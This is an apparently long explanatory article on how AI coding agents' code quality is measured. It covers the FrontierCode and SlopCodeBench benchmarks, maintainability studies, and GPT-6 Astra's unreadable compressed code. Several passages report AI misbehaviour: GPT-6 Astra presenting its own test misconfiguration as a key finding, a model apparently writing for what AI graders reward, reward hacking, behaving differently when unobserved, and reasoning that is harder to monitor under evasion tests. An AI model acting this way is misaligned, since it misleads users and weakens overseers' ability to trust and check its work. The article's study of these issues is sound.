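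SWE-bench Verified can't settle the question for current models because the best of them solve nearly all of its tasks, and OpenAI has stopped reporting results on it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes developers moving to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Like SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro is scored by tests alone.

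### A benchmark that asks whether a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode tries to measure that. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, built it with more than 20 open-source maintainers. The first version, released in June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 projects, and the maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code.

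For every task, the maintainer wrote a rubric and marked as blockers the criteria a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including less serious ones such as readability.

Programs run hidden tests and the project's own build and style checks, and they verify that the agent stayed within limits on how much of the code it may change. They also run the agent's new tests on the original, broken code, where those tests must fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. If a task has many valid solutions, a language model first adapts the hidden tests to details such as the agent's function names. A language model also uses the maintainer's instructions to judge whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

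The maintainers' judgement thus affects the grades only through the rubric, whereas METR's reviewers read the agents' changes themselves. To make the rubrics reliable, each task's author acted as a lazy programmer and tried to get a bad solution accepted, then wrote an unusual but valid solution to check whether the rubric would wrongly reject it. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate (wrong solutions that the grader accepts) 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro.

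One task, from a C++ project, asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in the program. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted code of this form:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages. If a maintainer later redirected warnings to a file, the second version would send only the first line of each warning there and still print the rest on the screen. Both versions would get the same result in a test of the program's current output, but the second is a blocker under the rubric.

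In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October the top score on those tasks was 54.6% under version 1.1, which gives zero to agents that look up the solution online. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, raised the difficulty again. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than version 1.1's, and its tasks have 43% more blockers.

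| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

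These scores are lower bounds on the share of mergeable changes, because a change that clears every blocker earns at most 1 and any other change earns 0. At least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's changes on version 2.0 were therefore mergeable. The shortfall also reflects incorrect behaviour, not just poor quality. Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as noticing that a bug in one part of the code also exists in a similar part that the request didn't mention. An agent that misses the second bug leaves the program behaving incorrectly.

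Cognition has a stake in the results because it also made one of the models in the table, SWE-2, by training Kimi K3 further with RL. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) uses FrontierCode 1.1 to advertise the model. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, which Cognition keeps private to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's entry for the benchmark in its directory, *FrontierCode 1.1*, carries the rating "Not enough info". SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, which is reassuring because the lead would probably have shrunk if Cognition had merely fitted its model to the older tasks.

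### Work other than code

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the criteria they apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. If an employee had submitted the results, every one would have needed revision or been unusable.

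That is a strict threshold. In METR's study, about a third of the human changes that projects had already merged fell short on a second review. But some of the faults that Hong and colleagues describe go well beyond matters of taste. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token allowance, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, put so much information into a chart that the chart was no longer clear. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and now partly automates that work.

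*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the next round, published on 17 November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

A combined automatic score can hide large differences between models, such as this gap of 17 points between models with nearly equal benchmark results. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) offers a possible reason, which is that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, and this may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, and Epoch's scores would look the same if the model were simply weaker at open-ended work.

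On research tasks, Hong found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. A report that doesn't pick out its key findings has a serious fault even if every sentence is clear, because readers have to find them themselves. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference would judge poorly whether a draft needs revision, and if a developer used it to score another model's writing, the reward could favour the same faults.

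## Agents build on code written by agents

A maintainer who refuses to merge a working change is predicting that it will cause trouble later, and researchers can test that prediction by having someone make a later change. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with agents making the later changes. The agents completed a follow-on task about five percentage points less often when they started from agent-written code than when they started from human-written code, and the usual complexity measures did not predict when this happened.

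### One task becomes two

Their method, CodeThread, turns a benchmark task of the SWE-bench kind into two successive tasks, in four steps:

1. Patel and colleagues empty a few functions in the old code, keeping only their names and parameters.
2. A language model describes what the missing code should do, including its exceptions and edge cases. An agent fills in the functions from this description. The human version is simply the original code.
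3. The agent's version stays in the study only if it passes every pass-to-pass test, so that it works as before, and still fails every fail-to-pass test, so that it hasn't already solved the next task.
4. The same agent receives the original problem report twice, once with the human version of the code and once with its own. The benchmark's usual tests decide whether each attempt succeeds.

The two runs use the same agent, follow-on task and tests, so a consistent difference in success must come from the starting code.

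The study drew on 1,377 suitable instances from four benchmarks, covering 78 projects and ten programming languages. Many dropped out at the third step. GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, the two models with the most results, have 704 and 754 usable instances. For comparisons between models, Patel and colleagues use only the 406 that all four models share. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the agent builds on its own code instead of human code:

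| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench, new features (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The average drop is 5.5 points, but it clearly depends on the model. Over all four benchmarks, GPT-5 solved as many tasks on its own code as on human code, while GLM 4.7 solved 39 fewer and the other two models 25 fewer each. The largest drop is GLM 4.7's on SWE-Bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. Models did as well or better on agent code in four of the sixteen model-benchmark pairs, but Claude's gain on FeatBench and GPT-5's on SWE-bench Multilingual are one task each. GPT-5's 12.5-point loss on FeatBench is only two tasks.

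The size of the drop also depends on the type of task. Averaged over the models, it was 8.2 points for refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour), 6.8 for tasks that combine refactoring with a new feature, 6.3 for new features and 4.1 for bug fixes.

Each agent made only one attempt from each starting point. An agent can pass on one attempt and fail on the next from the same code, so some of these differences are noise. Across all the usable instances, not just the shared ones, the two runs ended differently in 454 of about 2,560 comparisons. The agent succeeded only on human code in 64.3% of the 454, and only on agent code in the other 35.7%. If the starting code made no difference, the split would be close to even, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the observed split is about six standard deviations away. Chance could easily explain the gap in a single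 cell of the table, but it is unlikely to explain the overall gap, even though the cases aren't fully independent because the same tasks recur across models.

### What predicted the failures

Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 differing cases with complete data to find out what distinguishes the two kinds of outcome. For each feature, the regression estimates an odds ratio, the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds that the agent succeeded only on human code. A ratio of 1 means no relationship.

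| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cyclomatic complexity in the agent's starting code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Higher cognitive complexity (which also counts nesting) | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Higher Halstead volume (based on counts of operators and operands) | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| More lines of code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Changed input validation or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
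| More lines in the follow-on change | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Task easier for the other three models | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

None of the four measures of the starting code predicted the outcome. Their intervals are wide, partly because such measures tend to rise together, so a moderate effect remains possible. The length of the follow-on change did predict the outcome, but it is known only after the later work is done. Input validation and error handling was the only property of the starting code with a detectable effect. A language model labeled the code for this property, and a human check confirmed the label in 48 of 50 cases. With a second judge model, the odds ratio was similar, at 1.70.

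One example is the C function `clusterManagerMoveSlot`, which moves part of the stored data between machines in a database cluster. If the move fails, the human version returns zero so the calling code can react. The agent's version checks the error message for certain keywords and, if it finds them, prints the error and continues. Both versions passed the existing tests, presumably because no test triggers that error. The agent then made the follow-on change to its own version without correcting the error handling, so a follow-on test failed.

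The extra keyword check makes the agent's function more complex than the human one. In a Python task from the same study, the agent's code instead lacked a check. The human code rejects a call with two lists as arguments, but the agent's code accepts them and builds a result. The follow-on change edited a different function, so the check was still missing and a test that expects the rejection failed. In this case, the faulty code has fewer decisions than the human code. Mistakes in validation can therefore raise or lower a complexity score, which may be why the score predicts so little.

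These mistakes explain only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues had a judge model examine 262 cases in which the agent succeeded when it started from human code but failed when it started from agent code, and the two starting versions differed in substance. The follow-on change left that difference intact in 86% of the cases, but the judge traced the failing test to the difference in only 54 cases (20.6%). Most of the other failures have no known cause.

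A related experiment also suggests that faulty behaviour is the main problem. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on the developers'. Unlike CodeThread, this experiment kept agent changes that had failed their tests, and two-thirds of the inherited projects already failed some test from an earlier change. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task was not already solved, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% interval −0.5 to 6.1).

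That doesn't fit perfectly with CodeThread, where a gap remained even though the inherited code passed its tests. The tests may explain the difference, because Pan and colleagues checked each earlier change for exactly the behaviour it was meant to add, while CodeThread used the project's existing tests, which can leave error handling unchecked. Pan and colleagues' tasks were also small, with a median of 17 changed lines in the developers' solution.

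By the covariance rule, adding a complexity penalty to a test-based reward can make later changes more likely to succeed only to the extent that simpler attempts are easier to build on, and CodeThread found no sign that they are. In the example with the two lists, the penalty would favour the faulty version. Tests of invalid input and failed operations would do more to prevent such faults. A developer could also reward later success directly by running a follow-on task on every attempt, but that would require at least one more agent run per attempt.

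### SlopCodeBench

In CodeThread, a bad design can do little harm because the agent fills in functions whose parameters are already fixed, and only one more change follows. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) lets agents design a program from scratch and then extend it several times. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

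One problem asks for a code-search tool that first has to search Python files for exact text and regular expressions. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. The specifications define only the program's input and output. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

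Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once, or duplicate the structure of other lines. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function f has a mass, and erosion is a ratio of masses:

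```
mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines in f)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
```

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 16-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and each small one has a mass of 16, so erosion is 200/360, or 0.56. If the agent splits the large function into three, with at most seven decisions in each, erosion falls to zero, although the program contains as many decisions as before.

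Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a 38-line main function that used Python's standard parser for command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. It now handled seven options by hand, repeating the same pair of branches for each instead of using a shared helper. No model solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, a strict standard because tests from earlier checkpoints also count.

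For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-maintained Python projects. Verbosity averaged 0.19, against 0.44 for the agents, and erosion averaged 0.34, against 0.68. Both grew several times faster per step in the agents' programs. The growth rates are harder to compare, since a step for an agent is a whole new specification, while the human figures come from up to 30 commits sampled from each project's history.

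Asking for better code helped. One set of instructions warned against very large functions, needless checks, heavy nesting and similar faults:

| Model | Instructions | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Solve the task | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Avoid listed faults | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Solve the task | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Avoid listed faults | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
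| GPT-5.5 | Solve the task | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Avoid listed faults | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

Under these instructions, the agents started from cleaner code, but it generally declined about as fast as before. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to end. GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer checkpoints. A second prompt, which asked for a plan before any coding, also reduced both measures and the number of checkpoints solved. The two prompts raised costs by 12.1% on average. However, when Kadam tested models on single responses rather than long agent runs, quality instructions increased the number of issues that a static analyser reported.

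### Whether simpler code makes the next change easier

Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.018) between how eroded the code was at one checkpoint and the pass rate at the next. If erosion made code harder to extend, agents should fail more often after a checkpoint that left the code badly eroded. Program length predicted the next checkpoint's pass rate better, with a correlation of −0.21, and had a correlation of 0.50 with that checkpoint's cost. These correlations don't establish causes, and longer programs may simply belong to harder problems.

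Changing the complexity experimentally avoids that difficulty. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran four newer models on SlopCodeBench and two other benchmarks. After every turn in which an agent changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A comparison group received the same general advice on clean code equally often, but no measurements. On SlopCodeBench, the measurements kept erosion low at every checkpoint and cut its final value to almost zero, compared with 0.05 to 0.70, depending on the model, without them. Repeated, specific feedback can therefore prevent a decline that a single instruction at the start of each checkpoint did not prevent.

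But the simpler code wasn't detectably more correct. When the agents received both the complexity reports and reports on code their tests didn't run, the share of hidden tests they passed changed by −1.7 points (95% interval −3.6 to 0.1). Another analysis of the same data suggested a small drop. Chapados and colleagues still expect simpler code to help in much larger programs. They also note that the newer models' pass rates on SlopCodeBench have little room to improve.

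Much of the fall in erosion came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged helpers that were used only once back into the functions that called them, in both groups' code, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. But splitting can be useful. They inspected 20 of the largest reductions across their experiments, and in 17 the agent had divided the code into named parts that could be tested separately.

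For *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) made a clean and a messy version of each of six projects, with the same behaviour, and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 33 tasks ten times per version. They work at SonarSource, which sells a static analyser. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. On clean code it used about 7% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The token saving varied widely between tasks, and 11 of the 27 tasks designed to expose a difference took more input tokens on the clean version. With pass rates above 90%, an effect on success would be hard to detect.

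*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In the study, models refactored 5,000 Python programs from programming contests. They were 15–30% less likely to break a program that scored as healthy on CodeHealth, a metric sold by CodeScene, where two of the researchers work. But low-scoring programs have more faults to repair, so the models may have broken them more often because they changed more of their code. The programs were also only 60 to 120 lines long, so the result is weak evidence about large projects.

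Overall, static measures predict an agent's effort better than its success. Developers have some reason to use these measures to reduce the cost of running agents, but the measures are weak evidence that an agent's next change will work.

### Newer models and human maintainers

The four models in CodeThread date from 2025 and early 2026. Kadam reports that maintainability rises with capability across thirteen current models, so the gap may have narrowed since. But the trend is uneven. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Claude Opus 4.7.

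A bigger limitation is that nearly all of these experiments use agents to maintain the code. Agents do a growing share of maintenance, but *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made 88.6% of the later modifications to code that agents had written under human supervision, and 85.7% of those to code from the autonomous agent Devin. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) put the human share at about 83%. It also found that people and agents modified AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. The AI-generated code may be stable, but it may also be that few people use it or that developers avoid code they don't understand.

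People and agents may find different things difficult. An agent can search a project for a function instantly and easily reread a 240-line function, whereas a person has to keep its branches in mind. Complexity could therefore matter more to human maintainers than these experiments suggest. Patel and colleagues did not include people because recruiting enough developers was impractical.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 151 human participants, 95% of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New participants, assigned at random, then extended that code without AI. Borg and colleagues found no significant difference between extending code written with AI and code written without it, either in the time taken or in the quality of the resulting code. However, the experiment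 ran in late 2024, when developers mostly used assistants that completed code or answered questions, and a developer had shaped each solution before anyone else extended it.

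## GPT-6 Astra's compressed code

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, gave OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra a single prompt one weekend in September and left it to write software on its own for 35 hours. In *Astra for Coding* (2026), he reports that much of the code it committed was so dense that he found it unreadable. He suspects that OpenAI's training rewarded the model for finishing tasks in few tokens and gave it little reason to write code that people can follow.

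Ronacher wanted a version of Python with virtual threads, which let a program run many tasks at once with little overhead, and lexical scoping, which here means variables that exist only inside one block of code. He let the model choose how to work, and it kept its own notes and started subagents that each took on part of the job. The agents had exchanged about 1,400 messages by the time he stopped the run. The model had added about 75,000 lines net in 79 commits, or roughly 950 lines per commit, but he found nothing of value in the result.

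Ronacher puts the cost at about $1,200 but gives two totals for the tokens used, about 4 billion in one place and about 1 billion in another, without explaining the difference. The cost fits the smaller total better, since 4 billion tokens would average only $0.30 per million. Even the later and cheaper GPT-6.2 Astra costs at least $0.40 per million, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

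### What was hard to read

Astra often put several statements on one line. This line comes from a test it wrote:

```python
self.assertIsNotNone(refs[0]());callbacks.clear();self.assertIsNone(refs[0]())
```

The test checks that Python frees an object once nothing uses it. `refs[0]()` returns the object while it exists and `None` afterwards. The line confirms that the object exists, clears the functions that were keeping it alive, and confirms that it has gone. Spread over three lines, the step that causes the change is much easier to spot:

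```python
self.assertIsNotNone(refs[0]())
callbacks.clear()
self.assertIsNone(refs[0]())
```

Ronacher ran two of Astra's tests through ruff, a program that rewrites Python in a standard layout, and found that the original version used about 10% fewer tokens than the reformatted one. Ruff changes little besides layout, so nearly all of the difference comes from omitted spaces and line breaks. Astra also crowded its C code, putting as many as four memory-releasing calls on one line. Ronacher says this style doesn't exist in the rest of CPython, the standard Python interpreter, which is written largely in C.

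Other code used numbers where a reader would expect names. This excerpt is from a function that registers a task to run:

```python
if _task_accelerator is not None:
    _task_accelerator[6](task)
```

To learn what item 6 does, a maintainer has to find where the program builds the list and count from zero. Nearby functions use items 1, 5 and 8. If someone inserts an item at the front of the list, all of these calls will use the wrong item. A name such as `register_task` would prevent both problems.

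A C function in the same project takes an operation number, where 0 means "call this", 1 means "add", 2 means "negate", and so on up to 72. Astra wrote it as a helper for tests, but shortly before Ronacher ended the run, code outside the tests had begun to rely on it.

The edits themselves were also hard to watch. Codex, OpenAI's program for running coding agents, provides a patch tool for changing files. Several subagents ignored it and wrote throwaway Python scripts that loaded a whole C file as text, cut it at a chosen phrase, inserted new code and saved the result. One such script, which changed five files, contains this:

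```python
p=Path('Python/intrinsics.c');s=p.read_text();idx=s.index('…')
```

Anyone following Astra's work has to work out what the string operations do or wait for a comparison of the finished files. On a Windows machine, Astra even used Bash to start Python, which started Node.js, which started PowerShell.

The agents ran words and numbers together in their notes, as in "all328" and "has117", and Astra later wrote a script to add the missing spaces, one pair at a time. Its task labels began as 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5a and eventually reached 8b2c2b3.

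### Why Ronacher suspects the reward

An agent can shorten a script that runs once without making later work harder, because nobody has to maintain it. Ronacher thinks that training for token efficiency taught Astra to shorten the code in its tool calls, and that the habit sometimes spreads to code a project keeps. He saw it mostly in tests, and in JavaScript or CSS embedded in web pages, which he calls "one step removed" from regular code. A habit carried over from tool calls should appear roughly there first, because a test or an embedded script resembles a tool call more than the main program does.

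He guesses that the reward combined task completion with token efficiency and perhaps a simple measure such as cyclomatic complexity. He is inferring this from the code, because OpenAI has not published Astra's rewards. The guess about tokens is plausible, since a 10% saving is more than enough for a length penalty to have an effect once most attempts pass. The guess about complexity fits less well, because most tools would give a function with some 70 numbered cases a very poor score, so a strong complexity penalty should have discouraged it.

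OpenAI promotes Astra's token efficiency. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, repeatedly reports better results with fewer output tokens, and a customer OpenAI quotes elsewhere praises how few tokens Astra uses on long tasks. The AI engineering newsletter Latent Space reports that Astra uses about 10% fewer output tokens than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, when both run at maximum effort. But a more capable model may need fewer steps, so these figures don't show that OpenAI rewarded brevity.

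### "Machineslop" in new projects

An X user called @tenobrus described similar code around the same time and named it "machineslop". 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, summarises the account in *Astra写的代码，人类已经看不懂了* (2026), whose title means roughly "People can no longer understand the code Astra writes". According to @tenobrus, when Astra infers that nobody will really look at its code, it solves the immediate problem in as few tokens as possible, disregards human readers and long-term maintenance, and produces code that only an AI can read.

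@tenobrus calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. @tenobrus proposes a cause close to Ronacher's. If enough training tasks check only whether software works, the model learns that quality doesn't matter on those tasks. Sol might still have written tidy code when unobserved because it had learned no other way to write it, whereas Astra had spent far longer being graded by machines.

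The two accounts differ on where the problem appears. @tenobrus had so far seen it only in new projects, where Astra drifted toward machineslop even when told that the project would need long-term maintenance. Ronacher's main examples come from CPython, a very old codebase with firm conventions.

One way to reconcile them is that Astra was working in an existing project but adding features that Python doesn't have, so much of its code went into new functions and tests with little nearby code to copy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the numbered list turned up in asyncio, an existing part of Python's standard library, right beside ordinary functions with descriptive names.

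They also differ in how sure they are about the trigger. Ronacher says only that he has a feeling that subagents behave more strangely when nobody seems to be looking. Neither he nor @tenobrus reports a controlled comparison, such as giving Astra the same task with and without a statement that a person will review the code. 机器之心 points out that a model that changes its behaviour when nobody seems to be watching could do much more harmful things than compressing code.

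### Other possible causes

Ronacher's prompt may have contributed to the compressed code because it left the way of working entirely to the model, but a missing instruction seems unlikely to be the only cause. Codex normally supplies some guidance. When OpenAI tested Astra on FrontierCode, the benchmark of mergeable changes, it added instructions to follow established conventions and avoid unnecessary complexity, ending with "The goal is clean, mergeable code." OpenAI says these resemble part of the instructions Astra receives in Codex. At least some of Ronacher's subagents ran in Codex, so they probably had similar guidance and wrote compressed code anyway. @tenobrus's experience with projects explicitly meant to last also suggests that there is another cause.

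The length of the run could have made the code worse. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, and Astra spent 35 hours reading its own code and notes. A few crowded files early on could have set the style for the rest. Ronacher's similar experiments with earlier models produced software that was imperfect but still digestible. Those runs were usually shorter, so either the model or the running time could explain the difference. However, he says he has since had the same problems in ordinary programming with Astra, which counts against run length as the explanation.

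The choice of project explains at most some of the oddities. An agent working on Python might well use Python scripts, as Ronacher warns. But he has also seen Astra write strange Python while working on TypeScript, and the chain that ended in PowerShell came from work on a clipboard tool. These examples are all throwaway scripts, though, and nearly all the published evidence of compressed code in commits comes from the interpreter run.

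Agents can start compressing their writing when space is limited, even without special training. 机器之心 reports that when Kilo, a maker of AI coding tools, limited the size of messages between Astra agents, the agents began dropping spaces and articles and joining words together. The article also cites research from before Astra's release in which communities of agents invented token-saving notations. Ronacher's agents exchanged about 1,400 messages, so a clipped style could have started in those messages and spread to the code.

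A user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu suggested that Astra could have learned to compress its code without any deliberate reward for brevity. Many RL algorithms use a discount factor slightly below 1, which shrinks the final reward with every additional step. If each token counts as a step, a shorter solution earns more. This is possible, but GRPO as described earlier applies no such discount, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra's training did.

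These alternatives weaken the case that training caused the change, but they don't rule it out. The strongest evidence for a training effect is that several developers noticed the same change soon after switching to a new model. But even if training was responsible, the change could have come from the text Astra first learned to predict or the examples it learned to imitate, rather than from its reward. Separating these causes would require training two copies of the model that differ only in the reward, and only OpenAI can do that for Astra.

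No one reports how common the problem is, either. Some users had the opposite experience. In the launch post, John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street says that Astra's code "requires less iteration to reach production quality" than its predecessor's. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but FrontierCode results also suggest improvement. Astra scored 5.8 points higher than Sol on version 1.1, although OpenAI mentions the extra instructions only for Astra, so Sol may have been tested without them. FrontierCode's tasks come from established projects, so Astra could score well on them and still write machineslop in new projects.

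### What a formatter can repair

The developer @kannthu replied that Astra saves tokens by leaving out line breaks and ignoring style, and that a formatter such as prettier can restore both automatically. This works completely for the test line above, where the model writes fewer tokens and the maintainer still gets three separate lines.

A formatter can't clarify `_task_accelerator[6]`, because it can't determine what item 6 is for. It also doesn't change text inside quotation marks, and some of Astra's tests contain whole crowded programs as quoted strings. Other developers complained of deep nesting, inconsistent error handling, and short functions that mix business rules with basic infrastructure, none of which a formatter changes. A critic on Zhihu defended Astra, arguing that the function names and overall flow in Ronacher's excerpts are perfectly readable and that the real obstacle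 to maintenance is the number of fixed values written into the code.

The part of the problem that Ronacher measured is easy to fix. The 10% saving comes almost entirely from layout, and nobody has estimated how much the unexplained numbers save or how much of a maintainer's time they take. Doug Colkitt, the founder of Superluminal, takes a different approach by having Astra plan the architecture and giving the coding to subagents running Luna or Terra, two of OpenAI's other models.

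### Code that only agents read

Ronacher calls much of Astra's code bad by his own human standard, but allows that it may be good for a codebase that only agents write and read. Before Astra, makefunstuff (February 2026) asked in *Code is not being read anymore, right?* why generated code should be readable if only models look at it, and experimented with a deliberately unreadable language designed to take up little of a model's context.

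@kannthu compares language models to compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. Few programmers read the machine code, and they can ignore it because the source code determines what the program does and they can regenerate the machine code whenever they like. Ronacher's prompt did not determine what his 75,000 lines of code do. Another run would have produced a different program, so the code is the only full record of how this one behaves.

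The compressed style may not suit agents either. An agent that navigates a project by searching can find every use of `register_task` at once, but a search for `[6]` will return unrelated lists. The experiments with agents as maintainers focused mainly on complexity and length, so they don't show how much unexplained numbers slow an agent down.

@tenobrus asks how much of what programmers consider good code depends on people reading and maintaining it. @tenobrus thinks people still do, though perhaps not for long. The studies of later modifications described earlier support the view that people still maintain code, since people made most of the changes.

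People also read code for reasons other than maintenance, such as finding out what an agent did after an incident. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra solving problems in fewer written steps. If reviewers can't rely as much on the reasoning, they need to be able to read the commands and the code.

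### Whether markets will favour maintainable code

Choi (2026), in *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future*, argues that competition will solve the problem. Soohoon Choi works at Greptile, which sells AI code review, and made the argument about five months before Astra appeared; Willison (2026) quoted it on 1 April. Choi defines good code as simple and easy to change, so an agent can read less of it to understand it and write fewer lines to change it. Both save tokens, so Choi expects models that write good code to be cheaper to use and to win customers.

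Choi admits that the trend so far looks bad. In Greptile's own data, lines of code per developer rose from 6,032 in June 2025 to 20,972 a year later, and the median pull request grew from 68 changed lines to 122. Choi attributes this to an early phase in which companies concentrate on getting AI to work at all.

The weak point in Choi's argument is the assumption that saving tokens and writing good code go together. Suppose a compressed function saves 100 tokens when an agent writes it but uses 50 extra tokens each time another agent has to understand it to make a change. Two changes cancel the saving, and after a third the customer pays more overall. A reward calculated at the end of the first task includes only the 100 tokens saved. For Choi's mechanism to work, customers have to notice the later costs and switch, so that the model's developer loses money too.

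Those costs may be too small or too irregular to notice. Trivedi and Schmitt measured only a modest token saving on clean code, and it varied widely between tasks. When dakshgupta (2026) posted the essay on Hacker News as *Good code will still win*, the commenter seamossfet objected that nobody has ever chosen a product for the quality of its code. That objection is more convincing for ordinary software buyers than for programmers who choose a coding model and have to read its code. Another commenter, beloch, writing under the heading *Slop is not necessarily the future*, accepted that the pressure may exist but doubted that developers will manage to train models that respond to it.

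### OpenAI's response and GPT-6.2

OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, acknowledges that messages between Astra agents may contain grammar or spacing errors, such as the missing space in "all328". It recommends telling the model that a person may read its messages and final answer, and that it should always put spaces between words and numbers. The guide doesn't mention compressed code in a project's files. The only coding habit it lists for Astra is a tendency to test more than small tasks require.

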